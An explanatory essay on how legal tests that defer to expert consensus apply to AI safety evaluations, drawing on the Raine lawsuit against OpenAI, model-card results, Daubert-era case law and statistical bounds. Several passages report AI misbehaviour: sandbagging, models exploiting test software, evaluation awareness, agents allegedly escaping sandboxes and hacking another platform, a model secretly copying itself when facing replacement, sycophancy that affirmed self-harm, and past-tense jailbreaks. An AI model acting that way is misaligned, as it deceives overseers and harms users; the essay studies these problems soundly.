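# Legal tests that rely on expert agreement, applied to AI safety evaluation

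## What the law asks of experts, and what happens when they disagree

Several legal tests depend partly on what a profession accepts as sound. In the United States, a judge deciding whether an expert may testify can consider whether other experts accept the method. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, expects a company to hold evidence that specialists would regard as adequate. Jurors in a negligence case hear what firms in the industry usually do, and some statutes require "best practice" or the "state of the art" without defining either term. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face all four tests. They examine their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and they cite the results when they release a model. Researchers who do this work do not yet agree on how to do it, so each test raises the question of who loses when there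 is no consensus to defer to.

### A dispute over test results

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California state court. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges, among other things, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could release its model GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in its court filing that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company added that the parents had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context.

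The argument about testing relies on GPT-4o's scores on two tests, which appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a technical document for two later models. In the older test, as the parents describe it, the tester gives the model a single harmful request, records the answer and moves on. An AI grader then marks each answer, and the score is the share not marked unsafe. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests about self-harm. OpenAI later built a second test from longer conversations, closer to how people use the product. On that test, GPT-4o scored 84.9% where the user expressed an intent to self-harm and 73.5% where the user wanted instructions.

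The parents argue that the gap exposes a defect in the original testing, because OpenAI designed a product for long conversations but judged its safety almost entirely on isolated prompts. They also cite OpenAI's statement, from the day they sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI says it deliberately made the new test harder, and expected lower scores, because recent models had come so close to full marks on the old one that it no longer gave useful information.

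These accounts are compatible, but neither settles what the scores show. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as length, so the fall of 26.5 points does not measure how far GPT-4o's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. The 73.5% score does not estimate how often real conversations go right, because OpenAI picked hard ones. But a perfect score on single prompts is weak evidence about conversations that last for hours. Researchers call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. If the case goes to trial, each side is likely to call an expert on that point, and a jury with no training in the subject will have to choose between them. The problem will recur, since OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit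 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### Two kinds of evaluation

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a pathogen. In one simple example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, on 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. Each question described a procedure with a serious error and the result of following it, and the model had to explain how to fix the procedure. To find the most the model could do, OpenAI first trained a version that would comply with harmful requests, gave it extra training in biology and let it browse the web. Evaluators call this kind of preparation *elicitation*. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered the same questions, and every model scored below their median of 42%.

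On another set, 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model scored above the human average of 40%. OpenAI weighed these and other results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the "High" level of biological risk defined in OpenAI's policy. Another expert could weigh the same results differently, and no outside rule sets how much each should count.

An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model tends to act as its developers and users intend. In one simple version, which OpenAI also ran, the tester gives the model a password, tells it to keep the password secret, and then plays a user who tries to trick it into revealing the password. The larger gpt-oss model passed 96.5% of the time. The self-harm tests in the Raine case are also alignment evaluations, because they measure how the model behaves rather than what it is able to do. More ambitious versions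 examine what a model does when it thinks it is unobserved. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this difficult because the model may then behave differently.

Alignment is now also at issue in court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. They allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from protected environments within OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Their account doesn't involve a malicious user, so if the developers cite their tests in their defence, the relevant tests will be alignment evaluations.

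### Why judges turn to professions, and what they take for granted

The simplest reason for courts to defer to a profession is that judges and jurors do not know enough to decide without it. In 1993 the US Supreme Court gave federal trial judges more responsibility for assessing science themselves. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this would oblige them to become "amateur scientists", according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the standard reference manual for federal judges. Another reason is that professional practice reflects past experience. Surgeons do many things because of operations that went badly decades ago, and they could not always cite a study for each one. A judge who tries to improve on such a practice after two days of testimony is taking a risk.

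This kind of deference works only if the profession meets three conditions. Its members must be recognisable, so that a judge knows whom to consult. They must share methods, so that two competent people who examine the same thing will usually reach similar answers. They must also find out when they are wrong. American courts sometimes consider this last condition directly. One factor the National Academies list is whether the expert's field "is known to reach reliable results" for the kind of opinion offered.

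AI evaluation fits these assumptions poorly. There is no licence or standard qualification for evaluators. Some work for developers and others for governments, universities or non-profit groups. On a question about pathogens, a virologist may be a better witness than a computer scientist. The amount of feedback also depends on the harm being tested for. When a chatbot gives bad answers to ordinary users, complaints and lawsuits reach the developer within months. Someone who tests whether a model could help a terrorist gets almost no feedback. If a dangerous model passes the test, the mistake may stay hidden until an attack, and a developer may hold back a harmless model that fails and never learn of the error.

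### Four legal tests

*Admissibility of expert evidence.* The judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert, usually after the other side objects. In federal courts, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court approved the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because scientists did not generally accept it. *General acceptance*, meaning agreement among the relevant experts that a method is sound, became the whole test, and judges could "count heads", as the National Academies put it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court reduced acceptance to one factor among several. State courts differ, and California, where the Raine case is pending, still requires general acceptance for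 new scientific techniques.

*Substantiation of advertising.* Before a company makes an objective claim about a product, it must have a reasonable basis for the claim, which the FTC calls *substantiation*. For health and safety claims, the agency generally requires scientific evidence, which it defines partly by whether the relevant profession accepts the methods as accurate. The commissioners or a federal judge decide whether the evidence is good enough. The FTC formally has to prove that the company lacked a reasonable basis, but in practice the company has to produce the evidence it relied on, and studies done after the advertisement has run usually do not meet the requirement. A developer that advertises a model as "proven safe for teenagers" would have to meet this test.

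A person who sues for *negligence* must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the *standard of care* (the conduct that the law requires in the circumstances) and so caused the harm. A judge rules on the duty, and a jury usually decides the rest. *Custom*, what firms in the industry usually do, is evidence of reasonable care but does not bind the jury, because American judges have accepted since the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 that a whole industry can be careless. Some cases may be dismissed before experts can testify about the quality of the testing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a claim over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

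Legislators who cannot write a technical rule, or expect it to date quickly, often refer to accepted professional practice instead. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, broadly the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices into their safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful models to follow protocols that reflect the state of the art. The company first decides what such phrases mean, but a regulator may later disagree, and a court makes the final decision. The authority that alleges a breach must normally prove it. EU law presumes that a company complies if it follows an officially recognised standard, but this presumption is of little use until the standard has been written.

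### How much weight acceptance carries

The law can treat professional acceptance as a *condition*, as *evidence* or as a *full defence*. When it is a condition, a party that must show acceptance fails if it cannot, whatever else it proves. The *Frye* test works this way, and so does much of the FTC's definition of scientific evidence. Acceptance is evidence under *Daubert* and for custom in American negligence law, so the judge or jury considers it with everything else and may decide against it. It is a full defence under the English rule in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor who followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted is not negligent under that rule, even if other doctors would have acted differently. English judges have since kept the power to reject a practice they find illogical.

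The effect of missing expert acceptance therefore depends on its legal role. If acceptance is a required condition, the party that had to meet it fails. If it is only evidence, the judge or jury decides on the remaining evidence. If it is a defence, a defendant without it faces the ordinary argument about reasonable care, but is not liable for that reason alone.

The state of the field matters just as much. All of these rules are easy to apply where experts agree. Courts also have workable answers where a field has *divided schools*, each with its own literature and record of results. Under *Bolam*, support from one respectable school is enough. US federal judges may admit conflicting opinions if both meet the reliability standard. The National Academies explain that in *Daubert*, after the Supreme Court sent the case back, the appeals court was willing to consider methods followed by "a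 recognized minority of scientists". A field with *no settled method* is harder for courts because, although its experts may all be able and honest, none of their methods has a following or a record that a court could respect.

In a courtroom, a divided field and an unsettled one can look identical, because in both cases two people with good credentials contradict each other. The difference tends to emerge only when a lawyer asks how often each method has proved right before. A witness from an established school can give some answer, while one from an unsettled field may have none. A judge who overlooks this will give one person's opinion the respect due to an established school. The appeals judges in *Daubert* refused to do so, holding that "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability" were not enough by themselves. Much of AI evaluation appears to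 be unsettled in this sense, though experts agree more about some of its techniques than others.

### The burden of proof as the default

When opposing experts are equally convincing, the *burden of proof* decides the matter. This is the duty to establish a point, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In most American civil cases, the party with the burden must show that its version is more likely than not, so a juror who finds the two sides exactly even must find against that party. In *Daubert*, the burden fell on families who claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Once the courts had excluded their experts, the families had too little evidence of causation left, and the manufacturer won without a trial and without having to prove that the drug was safe.

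The Raine case shows how the burden of proof can shift within one lawsuit. To prove negligence, the parents must show that a careful developer would have tested long conversations before releasing GPT-4o, and that their son would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken that care. Expert testimony showing only that the single-prompt test was weak is not enough, because a better test may not have existed in early 2024. If OpenAI calls its own expert to say that the tests showed the model was safe, it has to defend the testing method, and the lack of agreement among evaluators then weakens its case. The parents also claim defective design. Under one version of that claim in California, once the injured person proves that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product and applies that rule, inconclusive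 safety tests would count against OpenAI.

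## Finding out what AI evaluators agree on

A judge who asks whether experts accept AI evaluation will get a misleading answer, because an evaluation involves many decisions and experts agree on only some of them. Few evaluators would defend a test report that left out the prompts, but many would dispute that a particular score makes a model safe to release. A more useful approach is to start with the exact statement a witness or company wants to make, work out which decisions it depends on, and check whether experts agree on each.

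### Where to look

Three documents are good places to start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a two-day meeting in May of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists the open questions.

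None of these documents is a poll of experts. The Singapore participants agreed on what researchers should study, but that doesn't mean they approved any method, and a company can comment on a draft without endorsing it. The documents also share contributors. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the first and helped to steer the second, and the researcher Stephen Casper worked on all three. If a lawyer presents them as three independent sources, the other side can easily point to this overlap. The documents are stronger evidence of agreement where they go against the interests of people who took part. For example, companies that cite their own test results helped to review the Safety Report, and its final text includes the judgement that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release.

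Ziosi and colleagues also sorted their open problems into three types: those where experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established ways of managing risk, and those where experts broadly agree but organisations do not follow their recommendations. The third type matters to a lawyer because it suggests that a company fell short of accepted practice, rather than that no accepted practice existed. The classification is the researchers' own judgement, but it is more precise than saying that the field is young.

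| Question about an evaluation | Type of problem, according to Ziosi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| How can capability tests stay valid and repeatable as models improve? | No consensus |
| How can testers infer real-world effects from results? | No consensus |
| How can models of risk cover dangers that interact? | No consensus |
| How much access should outside testers have? | No consensus |
| How far should decisions rely on capability tests? | Conflict with established risk management |
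| How should limits on acceptable risk relate to actual harm? | Conflict with established risk management |
| How can companies measure risk comparably when their baselines differ? | Poor implementation |
| How can developers apply their limits consistently? | Poor implementation |

### Choosing the threat and building the tasks

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help criminals attack small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ziosi and colleagues use a case like this to show how evaluators trace a path from a model's ability to a harm. The model collects the targets' email addresses, writes the malicious code and composes messages that trick staff into opening it. The attackers need less time and skill at each stage, so they attack more often, succeed more often and cause larger losses. The evaluator then decides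 which parts of the path to test.

Evaluators broadly accept this way of starting, and companies tend to look for the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Evaluators have no agreed way to show that they have found all the important paths to harm, or to allow for dangers that make each other worse. Rare disasters provide little history to learn from, so evaluators may have to rely on experts' estimates, and researchers have not worked out how far to trust them.

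The vocabulary can mislead a court. Cybersecurity specialists use "threat modelling" to mean working out how someone might attack a system, while AI evaluators sometimes use it to mean working out what harm the system might do to others. Two witnesses could both testify truthfully that a company did threat modelling but be describing different work.

Next, the tester has to turn part of the path into tasks that a model can attempt. Nobody disputes that a test needs construct validity, but much of the research literature describes tests that fall short. With multiple-choice questions, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut that would be useless in practice, or it may have seen the questions during training. Tests also become less informative as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, or standard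 sets of test tasks. On 29 of them, the best models' scores were so close that small differences meant little.

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable models. A company that treated those scores as evidence of reliability would have missed the change. The experiment is good evidence against inferring reliability from benchmark scores, but it does not show which test a court should trust instead, and experts have much less to offer on that question.

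### Getting the model to do its best

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly. Evaluators agree that testers should make a serious effort to rule out the second explanation, which is the purpose of elicitation. Besides the steps OpenAI took with gpt-oss-120b, testers may give the model more computing time for each answer or allow it several attempts.

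Evaluators do not agree on how much effort is enough when testing a model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Small changes in wording can also change the results. *Red-teaming*, in which people or automated systems search for weaknesses as an attacker would, has the same problem. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues note that the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they attempt and what tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives reproducible results.

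A model may also score low because it is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Researchers have observed this in experiments, but those experiments do not show how often it happens in ordinary testing. Sandbagging is a serious problem for elicitation because a better prompt may do little to raise the score. Some evaluators therefore make small changes to the model's internal workings and test it again. A sharp rise in the score would suggest that the first result understated what the model could do. An unchanged score is less informative, since the changes may have been the wrong ones.

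### What a hundred failures prove

If the tester in the ransomware case gives the model 100 attempts at writing working malicious code and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. At a rate of 3%, that chance is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or just under 5%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. Statisticians therefore give about 3% as the *95% upper bound*. Bounds calculated this way will be too low no more than one time in 20.

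If every attempt fails, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. It takes about 300 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

The bound applies only to this model, these tasks and the elicitation used. Suppose a second tester rewrites the prompt so that the model plans its program before writing it, and gets eight successes in 100 attempts. The best estimate of the success rate is now 8%, with an upper bound of about 14%. The first tester's arithmetic was correct, and it was reasonable to conclude that the model probably succeeds less than 3% of the time with the first prompt, but it was wrong to state that limit without specifying the prompt. A third prompt might work better still, and no calculation based on the first 100 attempts can limit how much better, because they contain no information about untried prompts.

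A cross-examiner should also ask whether the attempts were independent. Suppose the tester ran ten different tasks ten times each. If the model either always solves a given task or never does, the hundred attempts amount to only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises to 26%. An attacker who can try repeatedly also has a higher chance of success than the rate for a single attempt. At 3% per attempt, a criminal who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

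Experts would not dispute this arithmetic, but they do dispute the step from "it failed when we tested it" to "it cannot do it". In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues state that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If the model writes one working piece of malicious code under fair conditions, it can write malicious code, however poor the rest of the test was.

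An outside expert may have trouble producing that second, better prompt. The Singapore participants report a solid academic consensus that deeper access to a model allows closer scrutiny. But evaluators have not agreed on how much access each kind of test requires, and developers have legitimate worries about theft and misuse. If a party denied the other side's expert access to the model, it should not get much credit when nobody finds a better prompt.

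### Scoring the answers

Someone has to decide what counts as a success and how many attempts the model gets. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad protocol for safety testing that organisations apply consistently to the leading models. Organisations consider different threats, allow different numbers of attempts, use different judges (some of them AI models) and report their results differently, so two companies' scores on what sounds like the same test may not be comparable. A model can also distort its own score. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has described cases in which leading models exploited the testing software, or test cases they could see, instead of completing the task.

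Statistical practice is poor too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The low figure doesn't reflect a serious scientific dispute, since researchers know how to calculate a margin of error.

The choice of scoring rule can change the result by more than the difference between competing models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model was run repeatedly on the questions, which were arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every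 try, they averaged 86%, and the weakest of the five scored 80.5%.

The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use. They do show that an expert who reports a single score should explain that choice. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one working answer, so a dangerous-capability evaluation should usually measure whether the model ever succeeds. A parent wants a chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide methods every time, so the consistent score matters more in that case. A developer that reports the single-try score in both cases may understate both problems.

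### Comparing the model with people

Evaluators agree that a score, such as 40%, means little without a comparison, but they choose different comparisons. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with the median scientist on one biology test and with the average human score on another. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers also compare a new model with the state of the world at some earlier time, with their own previous model or with a competitor's.

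The last two comparisons can let risk build up unnoticed. Suppose companies consider a model acceptable if it is no more than 10% riskier than the latest one on the market. Eight releases in a row could each pass while the risk more than doubles. Ziosi and colleagues classify this as an implementation problem, since established risk management methods already use stable baselines. An expert who defends a comparison with a rival's model should therefore expect to be asked why the company did not also use a fixed baseline.

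For dangerous capabilities, *uplift studies* come closer to what a court would want to know. Researchers have one group do a task with the model and another do it without, then compare how well they perform. The Singapore participants recommend more of these studies. But they are slow and expensive, they need many qualified volunteers, and studies of weapons can create security risks. As a result, the evidence often doesn't include uplift studies, even though they are the easiest method to defend in principle.

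### Setting the threshold

Older industries state how much risk they will accept. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or hold back a release. Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but the probability and scale of harm also depend on who uses the model and what protections exist.

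Companies apply their thresholds differently. Ziosi and colleagues describe some as tripwires, which lead to a decision such as not releasing the model, and others as ladders, where each level adds stricter safeguards. Many companies also don't include a safety margin in case testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin.

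Ratings of company policies show little common practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check.

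The grades involve subjective judgement, and they cover what companies have written down rather than what they do. They may also look harsh because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. To address that objection, Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing policy on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance from other industries, whereas the analysis may require methods that are still being developed. A low grade on governance is therefore better evidence than a low grade on analysis that a company ignored available practice.

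Evaluators can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they can't agree purely as experts on how much of that risk the public should bear, because that is partly a question of values. In American aviation, a regulator makes that decision. A witness who testifies that a model's risk is "acceptable" is combining an estimate with a policy preference, and a judge can ask the witness to separate them.

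### From a score to a risk

The last step is to predict what will happen outside the test. The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, calls the difference between a model's performance in pre-release tests and in the real world the *evaluation gap*. It gives three causes: many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to, benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. In one medical study, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Other researchers bypassed safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

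OpenAI also encountered the gap in April 2025. Its evaluations reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become excessively eager to please, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

Some researchers are trying to calculate real-world risk directly. In one approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, they choose a typical attack, divide it into steps and estimate how often attackers succeed at each step without AI. They then use benchmark results to estimate how much an AI model would help, and combine the steps into an overall figure. They have applied this to nine models of cyber risk. The method makes every assumption visible, but its weak point is that there is little data linking benchmark scores to real attackers' success.

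At this step, experts agree mostly on what scores do not prove. A witness who says that a good score does not prove a model safe can cite the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, but one who says that a particular set of scores does prove it safe will have to defend that inference without comparable support. This favours whichever party does not have to prove safety, whether or not the model is safe.

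### Why alignment is harder to test

Most of these problems get worse when evaluators assess how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. One success can prove that a model has an ability, but no single observation can establish a tendency, which depends on how often the model does something and in which circumstances. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as good behaviour, which is harder than checking whether a program runs.

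Evaluation awareness particularly undermines tests of alignment. If a model recognises a test of honesty and behaves honestly, the tester does not know whether it would do so elsewhere, whereas a model that recognises a hacking test and hacks the target anyway has still shown that it can. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, gives an example from Apollo Research, a company that evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model said it might be in a test so often that Apollo concluded its own evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment. This is a striking admission from a specialist evaluator, although it concerns one model and one set of tests.

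Suppose that testers put an AI agent in 100 simulated offices and it never does anything harmful, but in 70 of them its written reasoning shows that it suspected a test. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the same arithmetic as in the example of the hundred failures, the upper bound on harmful behaviour rises from 3% to almost 10%. Even that bound assumes that the agent writes down its suspicions whenever it has them.

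Many alignment tests do not involve observing the model's actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one test, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that evaluators who use the answers to predict behaviour assume that a model's answers carry over to its actions once it has tools and can work on its own, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to the rest.

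They illustrate the first assumption with a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads this in plain words and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself to another location. An agent at work would receive the news mixed in with lunch plans, emails and company documents. It would have to work out what the news meant, and it could take many actions besides answering yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young admit that the evidence against the assumption is preliminary and that the question is still open. But a party that relies on questionnaire scores needs the assumption to be true, and at present it could not show that experts accept it. Testing agents in realistic simulations avoids the first problem but makes evaluation awareness matter more.

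### Agreement that may already be enough

Even so, courts and regulators arguably have what they need for many purposes. A judge can see that a company ran a test once, with a weak prompt, and kept no record of it, without knowing how to measure the risk of a biological attack. Evaluators largely agree on such points. According to the Singapore Consensus, an evaluation report should document the version of the system, the environment in which it ran, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the behaviour to a risk. Kelly and colleagues show why one run is not enough, and Ulurmak and Kurban call for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and to state exactly which version of a model they tested.

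The argument works when the issue is whether somebody tested carelessly. In the example of the two prompts, a proper report would have included the first tester's prompt, and any competent reader could have seen how narrow the result was. An expert who generalised from that result without disclosing the prompt would have broken a rule that evaluators accept, and a judge could say so without taking sides on anything evaluators dispute.

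Agreement among evaluators provides weaker support when a company wants credit for testing carefully. Evaluators agree that elicitation takes effort but not on how to measure that effort, so a company that spent a week on it and a critic who wanted three months can both appeal to the same principle. Evaluators also agree that reports should contain more than companies now publish, which Ziosi and colleagues find lacking in detail. Even full documentation does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. When researchers trained models to sound warm, they could have recorded every prompt and repeated every benchmark many times, and the scores would still not have revealed the bad medical advice.

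## Deciding whether an AI evaluation can be used as evidence

An expert on AI evaluation will often want to tell a jury more than the field agrees on, because the points of agreement are seldom enough to win a case. The other side will then ask the judge to exclude some or all of the expert's opinions. In federal court this usually happens before trial, after the expert has handed over a written report and the opposing lawyers have questioned the expert under oath. The judge can hold a hearing without the jury and consider material that the jury would never see.

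Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to apply reliable methods reliably, base their opinions on enough facts, and have enough knowledge, training or experience. Each opinion must also help the jury decide something in dispute. Under Rule 403, which applies to all kinds of evidence, the judge can still exclude an opinion if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Judges can rule on each opinion separately, so an expert may be allowed to testify on one point but not on another.

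### How judges came to assess the science themselves

In *Frye*, a murder case in Washington, D.C., James Frye's lawyers wanted a psychologist, William Marston, to testify that a blood pressure test showed Frye was telling the truth when he denied the killing. The trial judge refused to allow it, and in 1923 the appeals court agreed in a short opinion that cited no earlier case. The court held that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Judges who followed *Frye* had to choose the field, but did not have to understand the technique. Their choice of field could decide the outcome, since people who earn their living from a technique are more likely to accept it than scientists who don't.

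In 1993, *Daubert* moved the decision from the profession to the judge. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects, and their mothers had taken Bendectin during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and reported that none had found that the drug caused malformations. Eight experts for the families disagreed, relying on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical resemblance to other substances, and their own reanalysis of the published human data. The lower courts applied *Frye* and excluded this evidence, partly because nobody had published or reviewed the reanalysis.

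The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975 without mentioning general acceptance, had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. The Court suggested five factors: whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it.

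The families still lost when the case went back to the appeals court. Only one of their experts would say that Bendectin had caused the boys' injuries, and he did not explain how he knew. The others could say only that it might have. California law required the families to show that the drug was more likely than not the cause. For evidence about whole populations, this meant showing that the drug more than doubled the risk. Suppose that 10 babies in 1,000 have a defect without a drug and 15 in 1,000 have one with it. The drug then accounts for only five of the 15 cases, so the defect in any one of those babies probably has another cause. A sound study can therefore fail in court because it addresses a different question from the legal one.

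In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician named Robert Joiner blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. Some of his experts relied on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with much less exposure and a different type of cancer. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". It also held that appeals courts may overturn such a decision only if the trial judge abused their discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI evaluation, and an appeals court might uphold both.

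*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on skill or experience. A tyre analyst had blamed a defect for a minivan blowout that killed a passenger. The analyst looked for four signs that the driver had run the tyre underinflated or overloaded, and inferred a defect if fewer than two were present. The Supreme Court found no indication that other experts in the industry used this two-sign rule, and let the trial judge exclude the opinion. It added that acceptance within a field does not help if the whole field is unreliable, as with astrology. Agreement among AI evaluators would therefore not be enough to satisfy a judge.

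A 2023 amendment changed Rule 702 to state explicitly that the party offering an expert must satisfy the judge on every requirement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains that many courts had been leaving those requirements to the jury. A judge who doubts that an expert tested enough people must now resolve that doubt before the jury hears the opinion.

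Some states, including California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, still use versions of *Frye*. California's version generally does not cover opinions based on a witness's own experience, although judges there also exclude speculation. An evaluator in California might therefore face a stricter test for presenting a model's score than for giving a personal impression of the model.

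### A trial with novices

Suppose a man with no scientific training makes a poison, and his victims sue the developer of the chatbot he used. Before releasing the model, the developer had paid for an uplift study. Sixty volunteers with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the model and the web, and the other half to use only the web. Nine of the 30 with the model succeeded, compared with four of the 30 without it.

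The developer's expert wants to testify that the model does not help novices make dangerous substances. The victims' expert wants to testify, based on the same results, that the model more than doubles a novice's chance of success. Each side moves to exclude the other's expert, and the judge goes through the *Daubert* factors.

**Testability.** To test whether the model "helps with dangerous work", researchers first have to specify the help, the work and the users, for example by asking whether a given version raises novices' success rate on a given task. Developers withdraw old models, which may make it impossible to repeat the study by the time of the trial. A developer can solve this by keeping the tested version and the volunteers' instructions and conversations. An expert should also be ready to say what result would have changed the conclusion. If the developer's expert would have called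 the model harmless whatever the volunteers did, the study did not test that expert's opinion.

**Peer review.** Companies often publish their own evaluations, and they may withhold details that could help an attacker. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court did not require publication, since some sound work is too new or too specialised for a journal. The judge needs to know whether competent people with no stake in the result have looked for mistakes. The developer could have asked outside scientists to examine the full study in confidence, and the judge can order the parties to keep dangerous details secret while their experts read it. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges also gave weight to whether experts had done their research before the lawsuit. The developer's study would pass that test, although a company about to release a product has reasons to want a particular result.

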